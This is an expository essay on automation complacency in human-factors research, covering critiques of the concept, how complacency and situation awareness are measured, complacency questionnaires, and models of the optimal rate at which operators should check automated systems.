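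A notorious example from psychology goes back to a 1908 experiment that Dekker and Hollnagel cite. Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to train mice to choose between two boxes. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with shocks of medium strength. Textbooks later turned this into a law that people perform best when moderately aroused, although Yerkes and Dodson had studied neither people nor arousal.

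Research on complacency began narrowly, with simulated gauges and radar screens, but the term is now used in very different settings. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a UXmatters article for software designers, describes a user who accepts a security fix recommended by an AI system because the system has been right 99% of the time. The user does not notice that the fix will slow the program down. The article describes such users as fully engaged and concludes that "People can be fully attentive and still complacent."

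Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh believed they were studying people who had stopped attending to the gauges. The user in the article read the recommendation and acted on it, so his mistake is a commission error, which is usually classed as automation bias. UXmatters defines complacency differently, as cutting back one's own checks in the belief that the system does not need them. That is reasonable to study, and it may matter more than glances at a gauge where people approve AI output all day. But showing it would require knowing how much the user would have tested the same fix from a colleague, and the proportion of gauge faults that people missed in 1993 is irrelevant to that.

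A concept can be used loosely in everyday speech and still be useful to people who define it strictly. Engineers give "stress" an exact meaning, and its everyday meanings do them no harm. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens could also cite a large body of experiments on their three constructs, and using a concept in a setting where it has already been tested does not overextend it. The evidence for complacency is more mixed. Pilots' results resembled students' in the simulations, but Thackray and Touchstone's radar watchers showed little sign of the effect. Experiments must establish, case by case, how far complacency extends, and its defenders can fairly say that they have been running such experiments.

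They have been less successful at stating the concept's limits. Innes-Jones made one attempt, in a paper that Aerossurance discusses. She found little scientific agreement on what complacency is or how it develops, and noted that earlier definitions had explained it through other constructs instead of as a behaviour in its own right. But past research suggested to her that its effects are most likely when people believe a system is highly reliable and have many other tasks. An investigator would therefore expect less of it in a lone watchkeeper on a quiet night with only one screen to watch. If he missed an alarm, the investigator should first consider boredom, fatigue or a badly designed screen. Researchers are also partly to blame for the term being applied too broadly. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, so it is hard to fault a writer on software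 design for conflating them.

The folk-model charge does not apply to the case of the operator with the fuel tank. She was doing several tasks alongside an automated monitor that she had reason to think dependable, and researchers first measured the complacency effect in exactly that situation. But this does not make it fair to call her complacent, because she had been told to do the work that took her eyes off the gauges.

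Recording her eye movements would not settle the third charge for anyone else either, which makes this charge different from the other two. Careful measurement in a simulator shows what people did there. Anyone who applies the result to a ship's bridge or a software company still has to show that the bridge or the company is similar to the simulator in the ways that matter.

### Describing performance instead

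Dekker and Hollnagel wanted human-factors researchers to pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance. They connected this with how researchers choose what to measure. A good model identifies what is essential to performing a task, and researchers can then use its parameters to decide what to measure. In their view, the field too often started with the measure instead. They described workload, for example, as "a measure defined by consensus, rather than by reference to a model".

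Someone describing the operator in the simulation in their style might write that correcting the fuel took her fourteen seconds, that she normally glanced at the gauges after each pump she switched, and that the fault came and went before she had finished with the second pump. This description doesn't mention her attitude. A designer could also use it to find remedies, such as keeping the warning on the screen until someone acknowledges it. Lützhöft and Dekker's account of the *Royal Majesty* is persuasive for similar reasons, since it includes a warning code that a designer can enlarge.

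Hollnagel had earlier proposed a more general model, which grades performance by how much control people have over events. The lowest level is scrambled control, in which people choose their next action almost at random. The next two levels are opportunistic and tactical control, and the highest is strategic control, in which people plan well ahead. The model relies on an inferred state of mind as well as on performance, because the level of control depends partly on how much time people *think* they have.

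The same difficulty returns in the later work. Hollnagel and Dekker's 2024 article on the ironies of human factors centres on "performance variability", meaning people's habit of adjusting how they work to suit the conditions. Their best example comes from a study of anaesthetic teams given a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. As supplied, the system did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation the technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and called up a particular window with a fixed scale. They came to call the result the "normal" screen. Anyone in the operating theatre could have confirmed each step without guessing at the technicians' state of mind.

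Variability is less convincing as a general explanation. Hollnagel and Dekker write that systems mostly work because people's variability makes up for deficiencies in the design. But the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had also adjusted to their conditions. Their receiver was nearly always right, so they stopped comparing it with anything else. If variability explains both successful operations and the ship's grounding, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it, so the second charge applies here too. Hollnagel and Dekker add that variability should stay "within acceptable limits", but they do not explain how to determine those limits. Parasuraman and Manzey do not explain how to determine their "some standard or optimal value" either.

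Hollnagel and Dekker also reintroduce states of mind. They describe a person and a machine together as a joint cognitive system, and they quote a definition of a cognitive system, from a 1983 paper by Hollnagel and David Woods, that refers to goals, knowledge of the world and knowledge of itself. They also recommend asking workers why their way of doing a job makes sense, and what is "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". These are excellent questions, probably better than most questionnaires, but the answers are still self-reports, which are one kind of evidence that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had offered for their constructs.

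The term "folk model" can also be stretched. In the blog post *Folk models*, Skeptical DoDo (2010) quotes with delight the three charges from Dekker's textbook and applies them to creationism, alternative medicine and psychic phenomena. Dekker is no more responsible for this use than Parasuraman was for UXmatters.

The problems with Dekker and Hollnagel's alternative do not make complacency a sounder concept, but they do suggest that the proposal works best in its modest form, as advice to record what people did before deciding what was wrong with them. Even then, an engineer cannot predict from an exact account of one operator's fourteen seconds what another operator will do, or what the same operator would do at a different console. Prediction requires a generalisation across cases, for example that people look at a source of information less often when it has been reliable and they have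 other pressing work. This generalisation describes performance without reference to a state of mind, and an experiment could refute it. It is also most of what Parasuraman and Manzey mean by complacency, apart from their unspecified standard.

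## Constructs: what measuring complacency would establish

A camera in the flight simulation could show that one person looked at the gauges every twelve seconds and another every thirty. Both sides of the debate could accept those figures and still disagree about what a researcher gains by calling the second person more complacent. That depends partly on what the researcher thinks measurement is for.

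### Length and quality of life

Length measurements match relations among the objects measured. A longer rod gets a larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. Measurement theorists call this representational measurement. These relations exist whether or not anyone measures the rods, so a measurement of them can be wrong.

With a quality-of-life questionnaire, by contrast, a doctor might ask a patient about pain, sleep and friendships, then add up the answers. Different questions would produce a different total, and no further fact about the patient would show which total is right. The statistician David Hand calls this operational measurement, because the procedure defines what it measures. Doctors may still have a good reason to keep the score, which in Hand's example might help them predict the risk of suicide. Hand places most measurements somewhere between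 these two extremes.

In the 1930s, physicists and psychologists disagreed about whether sensations could be measured, and a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered the question. It focused on a loudness scale devised by the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. The physicist Norman Campbell thought such scales were meaningless without an explanation of what it meant to add one sensation to another. Stevens responded in 1946 by defining measurement more broadly, as assigning numerals to things "according to rules".

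Stevens's definition allowed psychological attributes to count as measurable, but it is so broad that a researcher who consistently counted pilots' yawns and called the total "complacency" would satisfy it. The claim that complacency can be measured therefore means very little until someone shows what the numbers represent or predict.

Counting an operator's looks at a gauge is fairly close to measuring length. Ten looks in one half hour and five in the next make fifteen, and a second camera should give the same total. But Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency as monitoring below a standard, and a camera does not record the standard. Hand also warned that researchers may use one name for variables with subtly different definitions. Researchers have used "complacency" for missed failures, infrequent looks and questionnaire answers, and the same person could seem complacent on one measure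 and vigilant on another.

### Whether constructs create their own evidence

Dekker, Nyce, van Winsen and Henriqson argued in 2010 that human-factors constructs "create a particular empirical world" that would not exist without them, more than they reflect the world. Applied to complacency, the argument would be that a researcher who already has the concept builds a task in which automation sometimes fails, counts the failures people miss, and reports the count as a finding about complacency. Others repeat the procedure, and after thirty years the concept has a large literature. Two of the four later added that researchers can find such support for almost any construct in the field, because they collect the data specified by the field's models and judge those data by the models' own criteria.

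The size of a literature proves little; phrenologists, for example, measured many skulls. But starting with a concept does not guarantee finding evidence for it. Thackray and Touchstone's concept of complacency determined which reactions they timed and what they would have counted as slow, yet they mostly failed to find the complacency they had predicted.

The argument is stronger against a score that exists only because of a questionnaire. If someone scores 58 on a complacency scale, researchers can check that score only against other things the person says or does.

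### De Winter's proposed settlement

Joost de Winter, a human-factors researcher at Delft University of Technology, tried to settle the dispute in 2014 by placing constructs such as workload and situation awareness near the operational end of Hand's range. On this view, researchers need to show only that their measure of workload predicts something useful, not that workload is a real entity in the operator's head. This agreed with the defenders' position in one respect, since Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had called their constructs valuable for "understanding and predicting" how people and systems perform.

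De Winter then agreed with the critics that the field did not meet this standard. He searched Google Scholar for 22 workload questionnaires and found that one, NASA's Task Load Index, had become far more popular than the rest. He saw no sign that it had become popular because it predicted better, or that researchers had corrected problems with it that dated from 1986. He thought researchers mostly used it because others did. Dekker's 2015 reply was mainly about ethics.

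The settlement fits workload better than situation awareness. The defenders had written in 2008 that situation awareness has a "ground truth", meaning that an experimenter can compare a pilot's belief about her altitude with her actual altitude. That is a stronger claim than usefulness in prediction. Complacency can only partly be checked in this way, because a recording can confirm how often someone looked but not that they looked too seldom.

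If complacency were treated as purely operational, calling someone complacent would also no longer accuse them of anything. Insurers charge nineteen-year-olds more because age predicts crashes, but a driver's age doesn't show that they drive carelessly. Similarly, a score that predicted missed failures would identify people likely to miss them, without showing that they had done anything wrong.

A measure becomes more than a predictor when researchers connect it to a model of how the outcome arises. Poornikoo and Øvergård (2023), in *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences*, compared models of trust in automation and found that conceptual models identified many causes but were hard to test, while computational models were easier to test and predicted better but covered only some of the causes. Complacency research faces a similar trade-off. Multiplying the chance that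 an operator looks in time by the chance that she recognises the fault gives a testable prediction, but it does not explain why she looks so seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey's model addresses that question by including the person, the situation and the automation, but it is harder to quantify.

### The dispute of 2024 and 2025

By 2024 de Winter was much less conciliatory. In *Ergonomics & Human factors*, De Winter and Eisma (2024) listed complacency among the discipline's terms, along with human error, workload and situation awareness. They argued that workload and situation awareness, the discipline's "flagship constructs", were inconsistent and had little predictive value. For example, textbooks distinguish workload from task demands, effort and performance, but the Task Load Index includes ratings of all three in its measure of workload.

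They also pointed out that questionnaires, reaction times and physiological measures of workload correlate only weakly with one another. This damages the 2008 defence, which relied on having independent measures. If a pilot's heart rate rises while her rating of her own effort stays the same, it is unclear which one reflects her workload. De Winter and Eisma objected to treating people's answers about how demanding they find a task as readings of a psychological entity, but not to asking the question.

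Mica Endsley, whose 1995 model made situation awareness one of the field's best-known ideas, replied with Farzan Sasangohar in *Human factors and ergonomics*, the article that calls the 2004 critique "debunked". Their better argument drew on Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Of the studies that used objective measures of situation awareness, 89% found that these measures predicted performance. The average correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

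In their rejoinder, *Ergonomics and human factors*, de Winter and Eisma (2025) accepted that measures of situation awareness predict performance, after earlier claiming they had "little predictive value". But they preferred a correlation of 0.26, from another meta-analysis, and denied that a positive correlation was enough to validate a construct. They wrote that people's self-ratings of almost anything usually correlate between 0.2 and 0.5 with performance. Researchers would still have to show that low situation awareness differs from being distracted or forgetful, or from believing that one could have done better.

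That comparison weakens Endsley's case less than it seems to, because her figure comes from objective tests. In the best known of these, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks, for instance, where the other aircraft are. A pilot cannot answer correctly just by feeling confident, but she might by having a good memory, so researchers still need to separate situation awareness from other abilities.

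### Why one average is 0.46 and the other 0.26

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Situation awareness therefore accounts for about 21% of the variation in performance if the correlation is 0.46, and about 7% if it is 0.26. The choice of test does not seem to explain the difference, since de Winter and Eisma report that simple self-ratings and elaborate tests did about equally well in the meta-analysis that produced the lower figure.

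A more likely reason is how the results were selected. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised Endsley's analysis for keeping only statistically significant results, those that chance alone would rarely produce. In small studies, only large correlations are significant. With thirty participants, for example, a correlation has to reach about 0.36.

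Suppose the true correlation is 0.26 and many researchers each test thirty people. Their results will scatter around 0.26, and a little over a quarter will be statistically significant. The average of the significant results alone will be about 0.46. The exact match with Endsley's figure is a coincidence, since real studies vary in size, but the calculation shows that leaving out the non-significant results could produce a gap this large by itself.

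*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) is the meta-analysis with the lower average. Endsley and Sasangohar objected that it ignored which aspects of awareness ought to affect which aspects of performance. The objection has some merit, because knowing where other aircraft are should help a pilot avoid them but may not help her hold a steady speed, and including many irrelevant pairs would lower the average. But researchers have to choose the relevant pairs before they see the results. If they choose afterwards, they can easily keep the large correlations and find reasons to discard the small ones, which would again filter the results.

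The lower figure is probably more accurate for a typical study. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance.

None of these figures validates complacency as a construct. A test of situation awareness measures what someone knows, whereas complacency concerns how often they check a machine, and someone who rarely checks can still know the situation well. An officer of the *Royal Majesty* who never compared the GPS with the Loran-C would have scored very well on a test of the ship's position during its earlier voyages, because the GPS was right. His neglect would have lowered his score only after the GPS antenna cable came loose.

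### The first complacency questionnaire

Psychologists have tried to measure complacency before anything fails, by asking people about their attitudes. *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993) introduced the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. Complacency potential is a tendency to monitor a system less attentively, as distinct from actually doing so. The researchers thought an overconfident pilot might behave complacently only when another condition was also present, such as heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment.

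The questionnaire began as 100 statements about automation, from which four readers who knew the incident reports picked twenty, including four fillers that did not count towards the score. People rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so totals could run from 16 to 80. The statements concerned everyday machines. One was about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller, and another was about relying on a video recorder's timer to tape a programme needed for a class. The average score among 139 students was about 58.

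The scoring includes a judgement about how much confidence is too much. For instance, agreeing that automatic landing systems have made flying safer raises a person's complacency score, although this belief is reasonable. Singh and colleagues interpreted high scores on such statements as overconfidence without comparing anyone's confidence with how reliable the machines were.

They reported that the scale was highly reliable. Forty-four of the students filled it in again three months later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. Internal consistency, which measures how strongly answers to different statements correlate, was 0.90 out of a possible 1. The 0.90 is hard to reconcile with the same paper's factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that people answer alike. The strongest factor accounted for only 19% of the variation, which implies an internal consistency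 of at most about 0.72 for a scale of sixteen statements.

A scale can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. *Lessons Lost* (2021), a review by the US research organisation MITRE, describes the questionnaire as "developed and then validated". But the questionnaire's developers had left open whether it predicted behaviour, because measures of complacent performance were still under development.

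Singh and colleagues (1993) first tested this the same year, in *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*. They gave the questionnaire to 24 people without pilot training who did the three flight-simulation tasks. Among participants with high complacency potential, those with higher scores tended to detect fewer automation failures (r = −0.42). The researchers reported this correlation only for that subgroup and called the relationship modest.

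Even "modest" may be an overstatement. If the high scorers were half the sample, the correlation is based on twelve people, and the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship (about −0.8) to a weak positive one (about 0.2). Analysing subgroups also makes it more likely that a notable correlation will appear by chance. An airline that used the questionnaire to screen pilots would have very little evidence that it was rejecting the right ones.

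### The revised scale

Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published a revised complacency scale in 2019. The original referred to outdated technology such as video recorders and library card catalogues, but they revised it mainly because researchers now thought of complacency as attention moving away from automation under heavy workload, and its statements hardly mentioned monitoring. They wrote ten new statements that named no particular technology and gave them to 475 people recruited online.

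The answers fell into two groups that were only weakly correlated (0.14). Five statements were about using automation to reduce one's workload, and five were about monitoring it, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." People who are glad to hand work to a machine are therefore not much more likely to think it needs no watching. The original scale correlated with the first group but hardly at all with the second (0.05), which suggests that it had mostly measured enthusiasm for automation.

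Merritt's team also tested twelve of the original sixteen statements; it could not obtain the other four. The four types of complacency that the 1993 researchers had identified did not fit the new data. Three of the four subscales had an internal consistency below 0.4, whereas the developers had reported values between 0.82 and 0.95.

To test whether the new scale predicted complacency, the team asked the same people how often they would check automation, such as a self-driving car, when they were very busy. The more people dismissed monitoring in the questionnaire, the less of it they said they would do, with a correlation of −0.38. The original scale barely predicted these answers, with a correlation of −0.08.

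The new statements are clearly closer to the subject. But someone who has just agreed that watching automation is a waste of time will probably also say that she would not watch it much, so the result partly shows that people answer similar questions consistently. In a regression, the coefficient for the monitoring statements was −0.42. It matches the figure from the 1993 experiment only by coincidence, because the earlier figure is a correlation with failures that people actually missed, and the later one concerns hypothetical situations.

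Merritt and colleagues knew this and recommended validating the scale against eye tracking and the time people take to notice failures. They warned that people might monitor more when the danger was real, which would shrink the differences a questionnaire could predict. They also assumed that complacency potential carries over from one technology to another, which no one had tested. A pilot who rarely checks her car's lane-keeping system may check her autopilot constantly because she knows what it can get wrong.

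Suppose later studies removed all these doubts and the questionnaire predicted exactly how often each pilot in an airline would look at the instruments. The airline could then rank its pilots by how often they check. But the lowest-ranked pilot might still be checking often enough, and the highest-ranked might be neglecting the radio to check the instruments.

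## The optimal rate of monitoring

An airline can't say that a pilot checks the instruments too rarely unless it knows how often the pilot should check them. Psychologist Neville Moray and systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki based their criticism of complacency research on this point in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Moray developed it further in *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003).

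### The argument from limited attention

Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, called normal supervision "essentially a search task", in which a supervisor scans many instruments to check that each reading is within its limits. The supervisor cannot look at every instrument at once, so checking one takes time away from checking the others.

A sensible supervisor should therefore look more often at an instrument that changes quickly, or whose neglect would do great harm, than at one that is steady or unimportant. Other things being equal, the supervisor should look rarely at an automated system that almost never fails, and never at one that could not fail.

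If a reliable system fails for a few seconds, a supervisor who has divided her attention optimally will probably be looking at something else and miss the failure, although she has done nothing wrong. Moray and Inagaki therefore denied that a missed failure is evidence of complacency. They required evidence that the supervisor monitored the system less often than the optimal rate.

Moray calls an operator who samples at the best rate eutactic, from Greek words meaning well ordered. A complacent operator samples less often than this, and a sceptical one more often. A sceptical operator's extra checks on a reliable autopilot leave her less time to watch the radar or look out of the window, so she will catch more of the autopilot's failures but miss more of everything else. It is hard to tell from a single incident which kind of operator was on duty, because a complacent operator may happen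 to look at the right moment and a eutactic one may not.

Moray and Inagaki also thought the word unfair. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Their argument about attention gives this complaint some practical support. If even a eutactic operator would probably miss a certain failure, telling operators to be more careful will not help much, and the designer has to make the failure last longer, do less harm or set off an alarm.

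As logic, the argument is hard to fault, but it makes every claim about complacency depend on finding the best rate of looking.

### Senders's dials

In the 1960s John Senders, an American engineering psychologist, tried to derive the best monitoring rate from the sampling theorem in communications engineering. The theorem applies to signals with no frequency above some limit, called the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is *W* cycles per second, readings taken more than 2*W* times a second are enough to reconstruct the signal. For example, if a pointer swings back and forth once a minute, a person who looks once a minute will see it in the same place every time and may think it is not moving. To follow the swing, she has to look more than twice a minute.

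Senders proposed that an ideal observer would look at each instrument about 2*W* times a second, where *W* is the bandwidth of the instrument's signal in cycles per second. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the test of this idea that he published in 1964. Five students watched four dials whose pointers moved at random, and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They did this for an hour a day for thirty days while a camera filmed their eyes. By Senders's rule, the slowest pointer, with a bandwidth of 0.08 cycles per second, needed a look about every six seconds, and the fastest, at 0.64, needed about 1.3 looks every second.

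The students came close to this. Their average rate of looking was 0.05 + 2.44*W* looks per second, and the correlation between bandwidth and looking was 0.98. Nobody had told them the bandwidths, so they must have learned from experience which dials needed watching.

In Senders's later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials, and their rate of looking was 0.18 + 0.61*W*, a much flatter line. They looked at the slowest dial about every five seconds, although the theorem required a look only every seventeen, and at the fastest dial about half as often as it required. By the theorem's standard, the students were, in Moray's terms, sceptical about the slow dials and complacent about the fast ones.

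That verdict depends on whether a person can read a pointer's speed as well as its position at a glance. If so, the theorem requires only *W* looks per second instead of 2*W*. The students looked at the fastest dial 0.47 times a second, and its bandwidth was 0.48, so by this standard they were almost exactly right about that dial and sceptical about all the others. The scepticism may also have been sensible. Senders thought people forgot the readings of slow dials and had to look again, which an ideal observer would not need to do.

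Neither explanation fully accounts for the results. The dials' bandwidths add up to 1.2 cycles per second in both arrangements, so the theorem requires the same total of 2.4 looks per second. The fitted lines imply about 3.1 looks per second with four dials and 1.8 with six. Eisma and colleagues point out that being able to read a pointer's speed at a glance should have helped equally in both arrangements.

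Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker. The rates at which their students looked at each dial correlated at 0.99 with those of Senders's students. But Eisma's students pressed the key within half a second of only about half of the threshold crossings, although watching the dials was their only task. Some of these misses were probably slow or mistimed presses, but the pointers crossed their thresholds about once a second across the six dials, so nobody could have been looking at the right dial every time. The students spread their looks roughly in proportion to the attention each dial required and still missed many crossings, as one would expect from Moray and Inagaki's argument.

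The eye tracker also showed that people were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, an effect Senders had suspected but could not test. This is a good strategy, because a pointer last seen close to its limit is more likely to cross it soon. The best rate of looking at an instrument therefore changes with its reading. An operator who checks a gauge ten times an hour may be checking too often while the pressure is steady and not often enough once it begins to climb.

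### Why the theorem does not fit rare failures

Senders's pointers never stopped moving, and an observer who wants to redraw their whole path needs regular readings. Someone who supervises automation mostly wants to know whether it has failed. If the sign of failure is a warning light that comes on once in five years and then stays on, the theorem gives the supervisor no useful rate of looking. Averaged over the five years, the light hardly ever changes, which seems to allow the supervisor to ignore it for years at a time. But the change itself is sudden, and a sudden jump contains frequencies with no upper limit, so on a strict reading no rate of looking would be high enough.

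Supervisors also cannot predict a sudden failure by extrapolating from earlier readings. Moray observed in 1980 that most supervised processes are fairly slow, and that a current reading usually allows a reasonable estimate of the near future. This is true of the temperature in a tank, but the position display on a ship looks the same whether the antenna cable is about to come loose or will hold for another ten years. Without any warning, an operator cannot know to check the display more often as a failure approaches.

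The theorem also leaves out consequences. It requires the same number of looks at two pointers with the same bandwidth, even if one shows cabin temperature and the other brake pressure. Moray noted that events can be equally informative statistically but matter very differently to the person watching, so nobody can say what response is appropriate without knowing the costs and payoffs.

Before Senders, Paul Fitts and his colleagues recorded where forty pilots looked while landing, and took the number of looks at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Because bandwidth predicted well where Senders's students looked, Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked most at the instruments whose pointers moved fastest. Fitts's team had not recorded what the instruments were showing, so nobody could tell which explanation was right.

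### The cost of looking and the cost of not looking

Jaime Carbonell, also working in the 1960s, added consequences to the calculation by treating instruments as customers in a queue. While a pilot looks at one instrument, the rest wait, and he risks one of them crossing its limit. The risk for each instrument is the probability that it will cross its limit multiplied by the seriousness of the consequences if it does. That probability grows with the time since the pilot last looked at the instrument. The best strategy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

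*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for finding how long a supervisor should wait between looks at an instrument to get the greatest payoff. It assumes that she resets the controls after each look, using the best information she has. The procedure uses preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method for working out the value of information before obtaining it. For each reading the instrument might show, the supervisor considers how likely it is, what she would do in response, and how much better off she would be than if she had not looked. The average of these gains, weighted by likelihood, is the value of the look, and she should look when it exceeds what she gives up by looking.

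On this approach, checking the machine is worth nothing if the operator would do the same thing whatever she saw. The value of a check usually grows the longer she goes without checking, because she becomes less sure of the machine's state. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which people were charged for each sample and for their errors, so that there was a best strategy, and they departed from it in consistent ways.

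In 2008, Sheridan was one of the three researchers who defended trust, workload and situation awareness as constructs. Other researchers have cited him for the view that it can be rational to monitor reliable automation infrequently. The two positions are compatible, since complacency may be real and measurable even if many operators accused of it were using their time well.

Christopher Wickens, another of the three, developed the SEEV model with colleagues to predict where people will look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. People are more likely to look at something the more it stands out from its background (salience), the more often they expect something to happen there (expectancy), and the more it matters to notice (value). They are less likely to look the farther they must move their eyes or head to see it (effort).

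SEEV mainly describes what people do, but an ideal observer would also consider expectancy and value. A bright, flashing display attracts looks whether or not it is important, so salience doesn't belong in the standard unless the designer has made the important things bright. Effort is harder to classify. When Eisma and colleagues placed the fastest dials in the middle of the screen, people looked at the very fastest one 0.55 times a second, compared with 0.43 times when it was in a corner. The dial needed just as much watching in the corner, but a longer eye movement takes time that could be spent looking at other dials, so an ideal observer might also have looked at it somewhat less.

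Three of the four factors made the *Royal Majesty*'s officers less likely to look at the GPS receiver's warning codes, which were small, out of the way and unexpected. The fourth, value, made a look more likely only if an officer thought about what a wrong position could do to the ship.

### An illustration with a failure that lasts

The best monitoring rate takes only a little algebra to calculate if the situation is simple enough. In an invented example, suppose an operator has other work to do, and each look at an automated system takes time that she values at *c*, in whatever units she chooses. Failures occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per second. Each one continues until she looks, and causes a loss of *C*, in the same units, for every second that it goes undetected.

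If she looks every *T* seconds, her looks cost *c*/*T* per second. A failure is equally likely to begin at any moment between two looks, so on average it lasts for *T*/2 seconds before she finds it, and undetected failures cost *rCT*/2 per second. The total is

*c*/*T* + *rCT*/2.

Looking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

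*T* = √(2*c*/(*rC*)).

Suppose each look carries a penalty of 2 units and an undetected failure a penalty of 50 units per second. If the system fails once an hour, *r* is 1/3,600 and the best interval between looks is about 17 seconds. If it fails once in 100 hours, the best interval is about 170 seconds, so the operator of the more reliable system should look away for nearly three minutes at a time. She will take 85 seconds on average to discover a failure, and sometimes almost 170. An investigator who knows only that she took so long could easily call her complacent, even though she is eutactic by this calculation.

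Because of the square root in the formula, the optimal rate of looking falls more slowly than the failure rate. The better system is a hundred times as reliable, but the operator should look at it a tenth as often, not a hundredth. The failure rate and the cost of a failure affect the interval only through their product. If the more reliable system controlled something a hundred times as valuable, so that an undetected failure cost 5,000 units per second, she should go back to looking every 17 seconds. She therefore needs to know what a machine could damage, as well as how reliable it is, to decide how often to look.

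How much an operator loses by checking the automation depends mostly on what else she has to do. If her other work becomes four times as urgent, the best interval between checks doubles. If she has no other work, she loses almost nothing by checking and should watch nearly all the time. This fits the 1993 flight-simulation experiments, in which people caught almost every failure when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

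Moderate errors in the monitoring rate also add fairly little loss. An operator who looks half as often or twice as often as she should incurs a loss only 25% above the minimum. An error by a factor of ten raises the loss to about five times the minimum. For the system that fails once in 100 hours, a sceptic who looks every 17 seconds therefore does exactly as badly as a complacent operator who looks every 28 minutes. An employer would probably notice only the complacent operator, because her mistakes end in late detections, while the sceptic's loss is spread thinly over all the other work she neglects.

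The calculation assumes that the operator looks at regular intervals, that she detects any failure when she looks, and that she knows the failure rate, which she may have had to learn from very few failures. If she looks at random moments instead, a failure lasts twice as long on average for the same number of looks, and the best average interval for the less reliable system drops from 17 seconds to 12.

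### An illustration with a deadline

Many failures do harm only after a certain delay, rather than a little more with each second. A car drifting out of its lane may do a great deal of harm, but only if the driver doesn't correct it in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator loses nothing if she catches a failure within *w* seconds and otherwise suffers a fixed loss *L*.

If she looks at least every *w* seconds, she catches every failure in time. Looking more often than that is a waste, so the best interval in this range is exactly *w*, at a cost of *c*/*w* per second. If she looks less often, she catches only a share *w*/*T* of the failures, and her total cost per second is

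*c*/*T* + *rL*(1 − *w*/*T*) = *rL* + (*c* − *rLw*)/*T*.

The optimal rate depends on whether *rLw* is larger than *c*, the cost of a look. The product *rw* is approximately the chance that a failure has begun within the last *w* seconds and can still be put right, so *rLw* is the loss that an average look prevents. If *rLw* is larger than *c*, the total falls as she looks more often, so she should look every *w* seconds. If it is smaller, she should never look, because an average look prevents less loss than *c*.

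If a look costs 2 units, the deadline is 30 seconds and the system fails once in 100 hours, then looking every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour, costs 240 units an hour. Never looking costs the same when the loss *L* is 24,000. The operator should therefore never look if the loss is 23,000, and should look every 30 seconds if it is 25,000. The choice hardly matters this close to the threshold, because the costs are nearly the same. With a loss of 2.4 million, never looking costs a hundred times as much as looking every 30 seconds.

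When failures must be caught by a deadline, a more reliable system should be checked as often as a less reliable one, unless it is so reliable that it should not be checked at all. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost function to a multi-task flight simulation and also arrived at a best strategy that was the same whatever the automation's reliability.

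It also qualifies Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that even an optimal observer will miss some failures. If the loss is well above the threshold and the operator can keep to her schedule, the best strategy catches every failure, so a miss is good evidence that she looked too seldom or misread what she saw. Their conclusion holds again once she has too many sources to watch. If each look takes two seconds, fifteen sources with 30-second deadlines fill all of her time. If someone adds a sixteenth, she will miss some failures however well she works, and that person is more to blame for them than she is.

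### Stakes and whose losses count

A rough calculation for the *Royal Majesty* shows that checking even a very reliable system can be worthwhile when a failure would be expensive. Suppose that comparing the GPS position with the Loran-C once an hour took a couple of minutes and cost two dollars of an officer's time. A year of hourly comparisons at sea would cost about $17,500. The grounding cost about $7 million, so the comparisons would have paid for themselves if they prevented one such accident in 400 years of sailing. At twenty dollars a comparison, they would have had to prevent one in 40 years.

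These prices are guesses, and in a crowded channel a few minutes away from the window could cost far more than twenty dollars. But the ship was in open water for most of the voyage, and three and a half years of good service from a receiver is not enough evidence that it will mislead a crew less than once in 40 years, let alone 400. If the Board was right that nobody deliberately compared the two systems, the crew were almost certainly checking less often than the best rate, even though they were correct to think GPS very reliable. Whether the officers or the company were at fault for that is a separate question.

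The $7 million does not include any deaths, although a grounding in worse weather might have killed some of the people aboard. Including that possibility strengthens the case for checking and raises the question of whose losses to count.

In the example with a deadline, suppose that a failure causes a loss of 240,000 units, of which the company running the system bears 12,000 and the public bears the rest. The company's share is half the threshold of 24,000, so if only that share counts, the best rate of monitoring is zero. The total loss is ten times the threshold, so if everyone's losses count, the operator should look every 30 seconds. An operator who never looks is therefore eutactic on the first calculation and complacent on the second, and neither calculation determines who should bear the loss.

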